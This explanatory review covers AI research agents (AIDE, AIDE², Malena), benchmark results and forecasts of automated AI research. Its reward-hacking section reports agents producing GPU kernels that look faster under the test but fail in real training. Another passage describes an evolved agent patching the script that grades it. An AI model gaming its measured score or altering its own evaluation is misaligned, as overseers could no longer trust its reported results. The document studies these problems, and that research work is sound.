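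The researchers may also have tuned their own system more carefully than its rivals. They fixed bugs in the other scaffolds and tried alternative settings, some of which made a large difference. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals on a ten-competition subset at maximum reasoning effort but had a 25% medal rate at medium effort, because shorter reasoning let it try more than three times as many scripts.

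Malena's success also weakens Jiang and colleagues' objection that a continuous session fills the context window. GLM 5.2 can take in a million tokens. When the researchers limited it to 64,000 and made it summarise its earlier work, Malena's medal rate on ten hard competitions fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Malena's long sessions cost more in model fees, an estimated $12.12 per run with GLM 5.2 compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, but renting the GPU for a day cost more than either, at least $24.

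### Weco's evidence for the scaffold

Weco's researchers argue that the scaffold determines a substantial share of what an agent can do. As evidence, an appendix to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares AIDE₀, a simplified version of AIDE, with AIDE₈₅, a descendant produced by Weco's experiment in automatic self-rewriting. Both ran with three models and a budget of $20 per attempt.

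On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems with no known perfect solution, AIDE₈₅ scored 1,858 ± 22 with the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash, while AIDE₀ scored 1,796 ± 24 with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5. With the better scaffold, the weaker model thus outscored the stronger one, although by slightly less than two standard errors. The gains were smaller on MLE-bench Lite, where the two scaffolds scored within one standard error of each other with Fable 5.

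AIDE₀ is also a fairly weak baseline. Its prompts for drafts and improvements include the code and output of every earlier attempt, whereas the released version uses short summaries. As a result, 48 of AIDE₀'s ALE-Bench runs ended early when they reached the model's context limit. AIDE₈₅ keeps its prompts short, so some of its advantage comes from fixing a problem that the released version had partly avoided.

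The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they made different comparisons. Srikanth and colleagues showed that a good tree-search scaffold can beat a poor one by a wide margin. Brilliantov and colleagues compared tree search with a model that manages its own work, and found that strong models no longer needed tree search. Weco's own MLE-bench result with the strongest model also shows little benefit from a better scaffold.

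The budgets also favour different designs. Weco limited spending, so AIDE₈₅'s short prompts left money for more attempts. Brilliantov and colleagues limited time, so Malena's long and expensive context did not count against it. The remaining disagreement is over whether further work on scaffolds is worthwhile. Comparing AIDE₈₅ and Malena directly under both kinds of limit would help to settle it, but neither team did this.

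### AIDE's design in later systems

Several later agents use AIDE's basic structure. MLEvolve keeps the tree of complete scripts and the draft, debug and improve operations. It adds operations that borrow ideas from other branches, a searchable memory of past attempts, and a search policy that explores widely at first and later concentrates on the best scripts. Toledo and colleagues describe Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 as an extension of AIDE's method to the entire research process, from proposing ideas to running experiments and writing up the results. Weco's production agent keeps largely the same architecture as AIDE₀ after two years of further development.

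Malena's model works by trial and error without a search tree. Brilliantov and colleagues examined Malena's sessions with GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 and found that the model usually built one general pipeline and then tried successive changes to its code, reusing trained models and data-processing code from earlier attempts. The model decided what to try next, whereas AIDE uses a few fixed rules to make that choice.

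## AIDE and forecasts of automated AI research, November 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, a month after MLE-bench came out, the nonprofit evaluator METR released RE-Bench, which gives AI agents and human experts the same seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. METR recorded 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Since each expert attempt lasted eight hours, the 32-hour comparison must combine several attempts.

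The tasks leave room for scores to keep rising. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, METR's Neev Parikh says a task is less useful once an agent can reach the maximum score. The eight-hour crossover was measured on 2024 models, and few people seem to have measured it since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review from September, found no later results for tests in which agents beat experts only on short time limits. Newer models have probably moved the crossover a long way. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

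### From benchmark scores to forecasts

Forecasters used RE-Bench mainly through a second METR measure, the time horizon. METR timed people on RE-Bench and two other sets of tasks, then estimated the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models managed tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario of rapid automation, later called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

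Safety policies draw on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI has used MLE-bench to track whether its models are becoming able to improve themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic based its assessment of the risk from automated research partly on a survey of how its staff use its models. METR (2026) judged that the assessment didn't adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

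The argument from benchmark scores to automated research is that as agents get better at engineering tasks, they will take over more of researchers' engineering. Research would then go faster and produce better models, which would make better agents. The weak step is the move from engineering tasks to research. Much of the work in research is deciding what to measure, whereas a benchmark supplies a clear goal, clean data and a quick score. AIDE's search depends on all three, and it needs the score to identify the best node to build on.

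METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their output as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

### AIDE², an agent that rewrites an agent

By August 2026, Weco had applied AIDE's method to the research agent itself. Srikanth and colleagues call their system AIDE² because it runs one search inside another.

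In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task much as AIDE does. It edits code, sees a public score and continues until it has spent a fixed sum, which covers both model fees and the cost of running its code. It then returns one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent of the same design edits the first agent's code, so each node in the outer tree is a complete research agent. The grade of an agent a is:

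```
g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r(t, x_t),  summed over tasks t = 1, …, T
```

Here x_t is the solution that agent a returns for task t, and r is that solution's score on held-out data. The outer agent also uses greedy search, but over versions of the inner agent instead of solutions. It reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, it becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

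The inner agent has no access to the held-out scores behind its grade, which makes it harder for a rewrite to win by overfitting. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best version on the public score but lost on the held-out one. The budget is also fixed, so an agent can't raise its grade by spending more.

The grading tasks covered machine-learning engineering, programming-contest problems and improving other agents' prompts and tools. Every inner agent used Gemini 3 Flash. The outer loop ran Weco's human-built production agent on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

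The first version was AIDE₀, the simplified AIDE. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent on the same tasks. In two repeat runs, the system accepted fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

The 0.778 probably overstates the final agent's performance a little. Grades vary from run to run, and the highest of nearly 100 is likely to include some luck, as AIDE's best validation score does. The production agent's 0.749 was not selected this way. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky grade can also put a worse agent in charge of everything that follows.

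#### What the rewrites changed

The final agent, AIDE₈₅, labels each draft with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "ensemble". Rather than always improving the leading script, as before, it usually divides its steps among the strategies with a formula that gives neglected ones a bonus. Every fifth step, it tries to improve the best script so far by applying a different strategy. Its short prompts also list recent error messages if at least 15% of its scripts have had bugs.

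Some of the new code has no effect. One rule penalises suspiciously high scores to avoid selecting solutions that scored well by luck, but the penalty doesn't change the ranking, and when Weco replayed the outside tests, it found that the rule had never altered a choice. Srikanth and colleagues concede that they can't tell which parts of the agent produce its gains.

Another change is harder to interpret. On one task, the held-out scoring script crashed on every test case if any case failed, and AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a good sign, because the system repaired a broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. But the patch also means that an agent's code could affect how its own grading ran, and some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repair.

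#### Tests on other benchmarks

AIDE² selected agents by their grade, so results on four benchmarks not used in the selection are better evidence. The table includes AIDE₄₇, the best version from the first half of the run, and gives one standard error after each score.

| Benchmark and measure | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
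| MLE-bench Lite, average percentile | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-bench, average improvement | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE₀ on every benchmark, so the gains carry over to new tasks. AIDE₈₅ also clearly beats the production agent on ALE-Bench, but the production agent is a weak baseline there because it did no better than AIDE₀. AIDE₈₅ leads the production agent by only about one standard error on MLE-bench Lite, and the two are level on FML-bench.

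WeatherBench 2, though only a single task, is the most surprising result because nothing in the grading tasks resembled weather forecasting. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting model. Both evolved agents found the same family of numerical changes on all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and the production agent each came close on at most one attempt.

#### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to represent. Selecting agents by score might encourage this, so Weco tested for it on KernelBench, where agents write faster versions of kernels, small programs that run on GPUs. The agents saw only a kernel's speed in isolation. Weco then used each kernel to train a real model. It counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up in training, or crashed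 there.

AIDE₀ hacked in 55% of the 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39% and AIDE₈₅ in 32%. The production agent hacked in 39%, so AIDE₈₅'s advantage over it is about three cases. The definition of hacking is broad enough to include honest attempts that happened not to carry over. It also excludes kernels that were never faster, so an agent that found fewer speed-ups would appear to hack less. AIDE₈₅ adds a reminder to every code-writing prompt that a hidden test will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable, which probably contributed to the fall in hacking.

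#### Whether the improvement feeds on itself

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, a term that has been used in predictions of runaway progress. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) traces the term to I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and notes that software researchers now also apply it to loops in which the language model stays frozen, including AIDE². In AIDE²'s main run, the outer agent also stayed fixed. Each accepted version became the code that the outer agent edited next, but never replaced it as the editor.

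For gains to accelerate, an improved agent would have to be better at improving agents. Weco checked this with what it calls an "ignition test". AIDE₄₇ ran the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent ran it in another three, with both starting from AIDE₄₇'s code. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. AIDE₄₇ reached its final range in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues regard the result as inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and more would have cost too much.

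The evidence on this point is stronger for another system, Hyperagents. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), when researchers moved an evolved improver from that project to grading olympiad mathematics, it produced an improvement of 0.630, while the original improver produced none.

Both arms of the ignition test ended close to the main run's 0.778, which could mean that this kind of rewriting was nearing its limit. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. A fixed model that edits only a scaffold seems to have a fixed set. However, the same paper found that human programmers also level off, so a plateau alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

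### Shadow evaluations of open-ended research

AIDE² received a numerical grade for everything it tried. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent performs without such grades. They gave it the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions and had the papers' original authors review the result, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't find the answers online, and each reviewer had spent months on the same question.

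One question concerned the personas language models adopt and how far those personas can be controlled. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built to handle. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold, had six days, $3,000 for model fees, GPU time and open access to the web.

It did all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The reviewers found its first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The experiments used small, hand-picked or artificial data, and the papers' conclusions went far beyond what the experiments showed.

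The agents began with their most ambitious idea, dropped it after a weak test and settled for a smaller one. AI reviewers, which the agents were told to consult, raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AIDE's fixed rules would prevent some of these failures. The model can't stop early, and the search returns to the best earlier attempt whenever a change makes things worse. But the second rule works only because scripts can be compared by score. The agents had no such score to show that an abandoned hypothesis was more promising than the one they had kept.

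Kirgis and colleagues also ran a small version of Weco's experiment. They gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot runs and had it rewrite the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. AIDE²'s outer agent may have had ideas just as poor, since the system rejected 92 of its 99 proposals, but unlike Kirgis and colleagues, AIDE² had the resources to test every one.

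Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team couldn't test Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but they repeated one evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol found better data but showed nearly all the same failures, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

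### The case for short timelines

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on tasks that can be scored. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

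METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides some direct evidence that this speeds up research. METR gave people eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study tested only one task, which had an easily measured goal and was the kind that suits AIDE.

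METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

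In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as weaker evidence that progress will then accelerate without limit. Such acceleration would require better models to supply more research labour, that labour to speed up research even if computing power doesn't grow as fast, and faster research to yield better models. Davidson argues that a doubling without a matching rise in computing power rules out the strongest claims of a bottleneck, but that one could still appear later. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even without runaway acceleration.

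AIDE² gives a small example of that bottleneck. Most of the resources went to running each new agent on the grading tasks rather than proposing rewrites, so more efficient or cleverer proposals would have saved little.

### The case for caution

The newest tests of judgment support the same conclusion as the shadow evaluations. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue.

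Companies' own data may also show slower progress than the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the ratios compare different kinds of work, they are stronger evidence that benchmark horizons translate poorly into hours of office work than that METR's trend is wrong.

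*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts that depend only on the growth rate are therefore better supported than forecasts of when a model will match a month of human work.

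The two sides disagree most about how much of AI research resembles AIDE's tasks. If laboratories make most of their progress by improving known measures, such as training speed or benchmark accuracy, agents that search well could automate much of that work without writing a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended work, and that rapid progress may not require the skills they tested. If it does, faster engineering will give researchers more results to interpret without making it easier to choose what to try next.
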